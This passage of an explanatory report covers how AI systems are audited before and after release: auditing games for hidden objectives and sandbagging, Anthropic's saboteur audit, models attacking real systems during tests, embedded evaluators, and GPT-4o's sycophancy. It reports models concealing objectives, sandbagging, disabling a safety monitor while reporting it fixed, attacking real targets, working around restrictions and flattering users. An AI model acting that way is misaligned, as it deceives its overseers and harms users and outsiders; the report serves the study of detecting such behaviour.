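- A person makes a meaningful assessment before the profile has consequences.
- The profiling has no other significant automatic effects.
- The people concerned can find out about it.

The cabinet adopted the regulator's position. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that Amsterdam had consulted, argues that this position overlooks further requirements in European human-rights law. The second condition would also be hard to meet with a pilot as small as Amsterdam's.

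In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reported that there was strikingly little evidence that the algorithms work. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examined five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, reports that independent evaluations of systems in use also remain scarce.

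Bias can also enter after screening, the step Smart Check was built for. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) described an internal analysis showing that the fraud unit at the UWV, a national benefits agency, had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Amsterdam's tests compared how often the model wrongly flagged different groups, so they would not have detected a difference in later penalties.

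## Language models examined before release, with and without inside access

Amsterdam could compare its model's flags with what human investigators found. Assessors of a language model usually have no such record, because nobody knows beforehand which faults the model has. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers therefore run blind tests called auditing games, in which they build a model with known faults and ask auditors who don't know the faults to look for them. Researchers can vary the auditors' tools while keeping the model the same, so these games can isolate the effect of access better than most real assessments.

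### A model trained to conceal its objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues described one such game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). During training, automatic graders often score a language model's answers, and the model may learn to pursue high scores even where the graders reward something their designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have this objective and keep it secret. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

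Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an automated auditor, a language model that could chat with the faulty model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. The auditor found the objective in only 13% of single runs, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers pooled findings from many parallel runs, the rate rose to 42%. The tools for examining internal activity and searching the training data, which an auditor with black-box access would not have had, were key to its successes.

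An experiment with one model and four teams is too small to measure precisely how much access matters. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and teams differ in skill as well as access. Even the clearest possible pattern, in which the only team to fail is the one with the least access, would occur by chance one time in four if access made no difference. Testing a single model also can't show whether tools that expose reward hacking would expose other faults, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

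### Models that hide their abilities

Companies decide how strong a model's safeguards must be partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. A model that sandbags, or performs below its real ability, could pass these tests and be released with too little protection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors had to detect sandbagging models without accusing harmless ones.

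A red team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

The auditors, known as the blue team, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read the models' test answers, question the models and examine their activations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes did better than the black-box methods and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered false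 alarms.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, and the blue team identified the one it had missed before. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team classified two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have gotten by labeling every model as sandbagging.

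Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this kind of training, because a company choosing safeguards needs to know what a model can do more than whether it was hiding that ability. An evaluator who can only query the model cannot train it this way. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that came to sandbag in some other way, and that detection rates from one blue team and a handful of models are not reliable.

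### Success rates with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 faulty models derived from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, and one method produced more secretive models than the other.

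The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool given to the auditor in addition to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
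| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answers, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from a separate automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. Across all four kinds of model, the five white-box tools together made almost no difference to the average success rate. They raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the more secretive ones.

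Extra access often distracted the auditor, even though it could ignore tools that did not help. When it adjusted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. It also neglected some of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did. The results therefore partly reflect how well one fairly small model uses its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to need less help.

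In some cases, white-box tools made a large difference. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the auditor recognised this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that breaks the model's activations down into recognisable topics, because the topics included AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 runs.

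The best tools required control over the format of the model's input, which a chat window does not provide, so the results do not show that an ordinary customer can audit a model as well as an insider. Even with these tools, the auditor did poorly on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The collection has no harmless models, so it cannot be used to measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm.

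### A test of Anthropic's own release audit

Anthropic audits its models before releasing them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of that audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models for comparison. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

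The researcher classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts. The automated tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence no longer showed once it averaged its scores over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other kinds of bad behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

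This was a relatively easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the monitor's detection functions and reported that it was fixed. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler saboteur, or one that recognised an audit and behaved well during it, might have gone undetected.

The saboteur models misbehaved mainly on tasks that resembled Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that these models would be hard to distinguish from benign ones without data from that kind of work. An outside evaluator who has the full weights but doesn't know how staff use a model might therefore test it on the wrong tasks.

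### Training snapshots, staff use and release

During training, a company saves snapshots of a language model, called checkpoints, and can test each one as a working system. Use often begins before release, since staff may start using a checkpoint for coding and research long before then. Some models are used only by the company's staff.

Anthropic covers one such model, called Model 2, in its risk report of August 2026. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it was specialised for internal work or too capable to release safely. An assessment made only at release would miss a model like this.

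The main public record of pre-release testing is the system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. It also covered tests of the models' behaviour around violations of Anthropic's usage policy, their reward hacking, and their safety when operating a computer.

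The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview combines evidence from several stages. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of part of the card, gives results for coding tasks in which testers supplied the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of these tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used automated monitoring on the model's outputs and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 100 per million and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 2 per million. For the release, Anthropic urged the selected organisations that received the model not to run it without monitoring.

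The test and monitoring rates differ widely partly because the tests put the model in situations chosen to provoke destructive actions, while the monitoring covered whatever it did. The monitoring rate also includes only detected misconduct. Neither rate estimates how often the model will cause harm after release, when other people give it other tasks. Faults in everyday conversation can also remain after pre-release testing, as they did with a ChatGPT update in 2025.

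OpenAI has gradually extended its reviews to earlier stages. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" level, safeguards are required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might circumvent human oversight.

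In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI required reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It also introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A review before staff use can stop a model while few people have access to it. But it relies on the company's judgement of its own work, when its researchers may be eager to start using the model.

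### Harm during pre-release testing

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had instructions to attack simulated targets and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products.

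The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. An internal research model attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

False instructions only partly explain the models' attacks on real targets. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, and The Next Web concludes that Claude believed this. But when Anthropic later altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real and ran the model again, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway.

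Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but limited in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not hide their actions and in some cases tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Even if that is right, the people whose systems were attacked had never agreed to be part of a test, and any safeguard added at release would have come too late to protect them.

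The company then built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests. In those run with its own containment software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, though models had made use of some faulty settings.

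In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Testing and staff use can therefore need their own ethics assessment, covering people outside the company whom a mistake could affect.

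### Outside evaluators before 2026

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. However, many outside tests used only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the most serious risks may arise while staff are using a model, for example if it interferes with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in them, such as monitoring that misses some of the places where staff run the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests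 models for deceptive behaviour, wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument. The July incidents still support the argument, because they happened during the testing that was supposed to come before any harm.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, describes a pilot that assessed models separately from their release. The pilot, run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risks of AI agents working inside those companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text can reveal reasoning that the final answer leaves out.

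### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. The following month, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to examine the unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks, although METR is there by agreement and lacks bank examiners' legal powers.

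A team of six METR employees works in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require certain redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

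METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

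METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

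In the pilot with four companies, by contrast, METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because an evaluator who sees more secrets is more likely to rely on them. Two reports on different subjects are too few to establish this.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot. The arrangements include a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, a procedure for settling disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

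Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest assignment whose terms are public. Six Apollo employees will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. The work covers most of the period between the first snapshots and release.

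Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a narrower task. It will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week project, which was due to begin in early December 2026:

| | Terms of the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Models | A handful, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, with raw chains of thought |
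| Other material | Selected internal tests, many records from earlier training and testing, and safety-case documents |
| Further access | OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve them |
| Money | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and supplies equipment |
| Redactions | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; Transluce can say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
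| Internal-only models | Transluce may not publish results about them |
| Unredacted report | Goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The rule on internal-only models limits what the public can learn from the earlier access. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model that staff already use, it could report the fault only inside OpenAI unless the model had been released. The board committee would see the report and might act on it faster than on a public one, but outsiders could not know whether the committee had acted.

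Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI chose credible assessors and valuable questions without being forced to act, but has not kept the promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details.

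### Dependence, confidentiality and security

Separating the effect of stage from that of access requires an outside team with internal access before release, and these arrangements come close to that. But the evaluators depend on the developer for that access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for a second, deeper assessment still has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

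METR's record offers some reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of its models automating research and development. It said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after that review, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. Choosing a critical evaluator may also suggest that Anthropic had less to hide.

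Confidentiality is harder to judge from outside, because the same redaction can benefit both the public and the company. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing it could help less careful developers build dangerous systems sooner, and Anthropic would also lose its lead over competitors. METR's staff can see whether protecting the public or protecting the company better explains a given redaction, but they may be unable to say why without revealing the secret. A government body with its own right to see the evidence could check such decisions without making the evidence public.

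Each additional person with inside access is another possible source of leaks. OpenAI addresses this risk by screening assessors and having them work on its premises and devices, much as Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024. The July incidents involved a different danger, faulty test environments from an outside partner. Evaluators who work inside a company's systems might avoid that kind of misunderstanding, but they lose some freedom to run tests their own way.

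Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove, reporting the results publicly. This resembles the scheme that Z-Inspection borrowed from aviation and nuclear safety, and it would make it easier to see later whether a company had acted on a failed claim. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and has discussed evaluation work with Anthropic, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

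An evaluator does not depend on the developer for access when a model's weights are public. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. The companies could not redact the findings or withdraw access to the weights. But METR had to wait until the models were released, and it could not learn from the weights how the developers' staff had used the models before then.

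## The ChatGPT update that passed its release checks and was withdrawn

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update had passed the company's release checks, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI started withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains what happened briefly, and its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) does so at length. These accounts describe a release decision in unusual detail, although OpenAI is the only source for most of what they report.

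Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to praise, agree with or validate users even when they are wrong. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

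Flattery is an ethical risk because people often ask for advice to find out whether they are mistaken. It can also be unfair to people outside the conversation, since a user who describes a quarrel gives only one side, and a chatbot that always agrees will misjudge the other person. But some validation is ordinary tact, so an assessor has to distinguish kindness from false reassurance.

### The checks before release

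OpenAI updated GPT-4o by training it further with several reward signals that scored its responses. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

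The company then assessed the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff's impressions after long conversations with the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | No problem reported |
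| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and has people try to provoke failures, but it reserves these checks for its most advanced models and risky new products.

None of the expert testers explicitly reported flattery, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release process included no test for these problems. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experienced people had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong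 call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained, and after two days of monitoring feedback and other signals, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

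### Why the checks missed the flattery

The best-documented explanation is that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, as the company has acknowledged. Such a test was feasible, since researchers had published work on measuring it in 2023. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the missing test does not explain why the company overruled its testers.

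It overruled them because of the A/B test, but that test was also flawed, because user approval was both a training signal and a measure of success. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in an experiment that counts them, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. Testing more people would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have distinguished helpfulness from flattery.

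Later evidence from another company supports this explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. It found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have already adopted false beliefs.

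The team also tested a preference model, which predicts which answer people will prefer and can supply a reward signal in training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into responses that undermine the user's judgement. When they selected the response the preference model scored highest from up to 32 candidates, such responses became neither much more nor much less common. This fits OpenAI's account, in which raw ratings encouraged flattery while a broader reward signal restrained it. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the new ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery that signal caused.

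In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. Whether people approve of flattery may therefore depend on the task and on how obvious the flattery is.

Some harms appear only over many conversations or in vulnerable users, but that does not explain why the release checks missed the flattery. Users noticed it within days, often from single replies, so a suitable test could have found it before release. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is a good reason to worry about harms such as dependence. For the flattery, the evidence best supports a combination of two causes, the missing test and the company's reliance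 on approval.

### New release rules and later scores

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as possible grounds for stopping a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to stop one even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations.

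Later models score better on some tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a list of benchmark results, gives sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more likely to give excessively discouraging or moralising replies. New generations do not always improve. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

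The scores also depend on what a test counts as flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at or near 0% on simple tests of sycophancy. But when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning on posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, it accepted the writer's framing of events in 50% of cases. The samples were tiny, with ten posts in the second test, but the gap suggests that a low score on simple tests is weak evidence that a model won't flatter users in other ways.

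Klem and Peters (2026) tested this subtler flattery on a much larger scale in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the community had found at fault, and gave them to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. An automated judge checked whether each response validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. In a separate test, the models judged 1,000 conflicts told from each side. A model that cleared both tellers of wrongdoing counted as sycophantic, since the two verdicts could not both be right.

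Klem and Peters compared the websites that the public uses with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and researchers use. The websites were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high. For example, if 20% of API responses were sycophantic, odds 7.56 times as high would mean about 65% on the website. DeepSeek was a large exception, clearing both sides in 82.3% of conflicts through the API but 43% on its website.

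The difference matters for release testing because providers' websites add instructions, memory and other features that the API may lack. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. A model could therefore score well in studies while the product built on it flatters users.

### How Clio groups conversations

All these tests require someone to think of the fault in advance. Conversation logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they contain people's secrets and are far too numerous for staff to read. Anthropic built Clio to summarise such logs without showing the conversations to an analyst. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

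1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the answers into groups by assigning each to the nearest group centre, recalculating the centres and repeating.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
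5. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
6. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information, and Clio arranges the rest into broader categories.

In a test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since studied how to extract private information from Clio's output.

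Grouping conversations can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them. Anthropic found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and banned them. For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

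Clio might not have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o. If an analyst asks only what users wanted, a group labelled "relationship advice" will look the same whether the advice was honest or flattering. The analyst also has to ask how the model behaved. Clio is also unsuited to finding a single catastrophic conversation, because it is designed to find patterns that many conversations share.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

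OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of crisis or dependence. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, a figure Sam Altman gave that month. It also shows how often an automated grader judged that two versions of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult test conversations.

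| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, since people who are already in distress may turn to it for help.

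Measuring something so rare is difficult because false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they did on Copenhagen's emergency calls. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. Counting the flags would put the rate at 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially, but its announcement gives no error rates for the detector.

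Another reason the scores on difficult conversations are uncertain is that clinicians do not always agree on what a good response is. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They still judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation.

OpenAI released the earlier version of GPT-5 in August 2025, more than three months after it had promised to take behavioural problems more seriously. The low scores suggest that OpenAI had corrected one blind spot but left others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still developing better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

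### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for a broader harm, disempowerment. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. If someone asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged, the messages may stop expressing what that person wants to say, though asking for help is not disempowering in itself.

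The study randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical tasks, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from none to severe for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Severe potential for distortion was most common for beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

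Flattery was the most common way Claude might distort someone's beliefs, well ahead of inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them. Claude treated everyday events as confirmation, and the users built on each confirmation over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. A test that scores one reply at a time could miss how such beliefs grow. One Anthropic test comes closer to detecting this by having a newer model continue a conversation that an older Claude model may have handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

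In 0.048% of conversations, the user had apparently adopted a false belief from Claude and acted on it. In another 0.018%, the user had acted on what Claude said in ways that appeared to conflict with their own values. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because many people would never return to report a regret.

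Some of the rates may also be too high. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human on 74% of 50 test conversations and came within one level on 96%. The team deliberately included many serious cases, so these results are of little use for estimating how often the model raises false alarms on ordinary conversations. If it wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would account for about 550 of the roughly 1,140 cases. Screening could also make the rates too low, because the small model that did it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the fuller analysis would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

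Potentially disempowering exchanges also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, roughly when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not explain the increase, which was gradual overall. Vulnerable people may have become more likely to use Claude, confide in it or rate its answers. The team could not check the trend against ordinary conversations because Anthropic keeps them for only a limited time.

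### Effects after the conversation and access to the logs

A log ends when the user closes the chat, so it cannot show whether someone who wrote an angry message sent it, or whether the relationship survived. Sharma and colleagues also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person whose dependence grew over months. They recommend interviews, studies that follow users across conversations, and randomised trials. They cite two randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' wellbeing.

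Experiments can also show that flattering advice does less damage than its tone suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. The researchers think participants learned something from the advice and discounted its flattery. A deliberately more sycophantic chatbot reduced this convergence, but did not leave participants significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

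These results count against the assumption that every flattering chatbot pushes people to extremes. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that effect in these tasks. The results are less informative about someone in a mental-health crisis who talks to a chatbot every night. Conlon and Schwardmann did find that people who used AI at least weekly were, if anything, less easily misled, but people can use AI often without depending on it.

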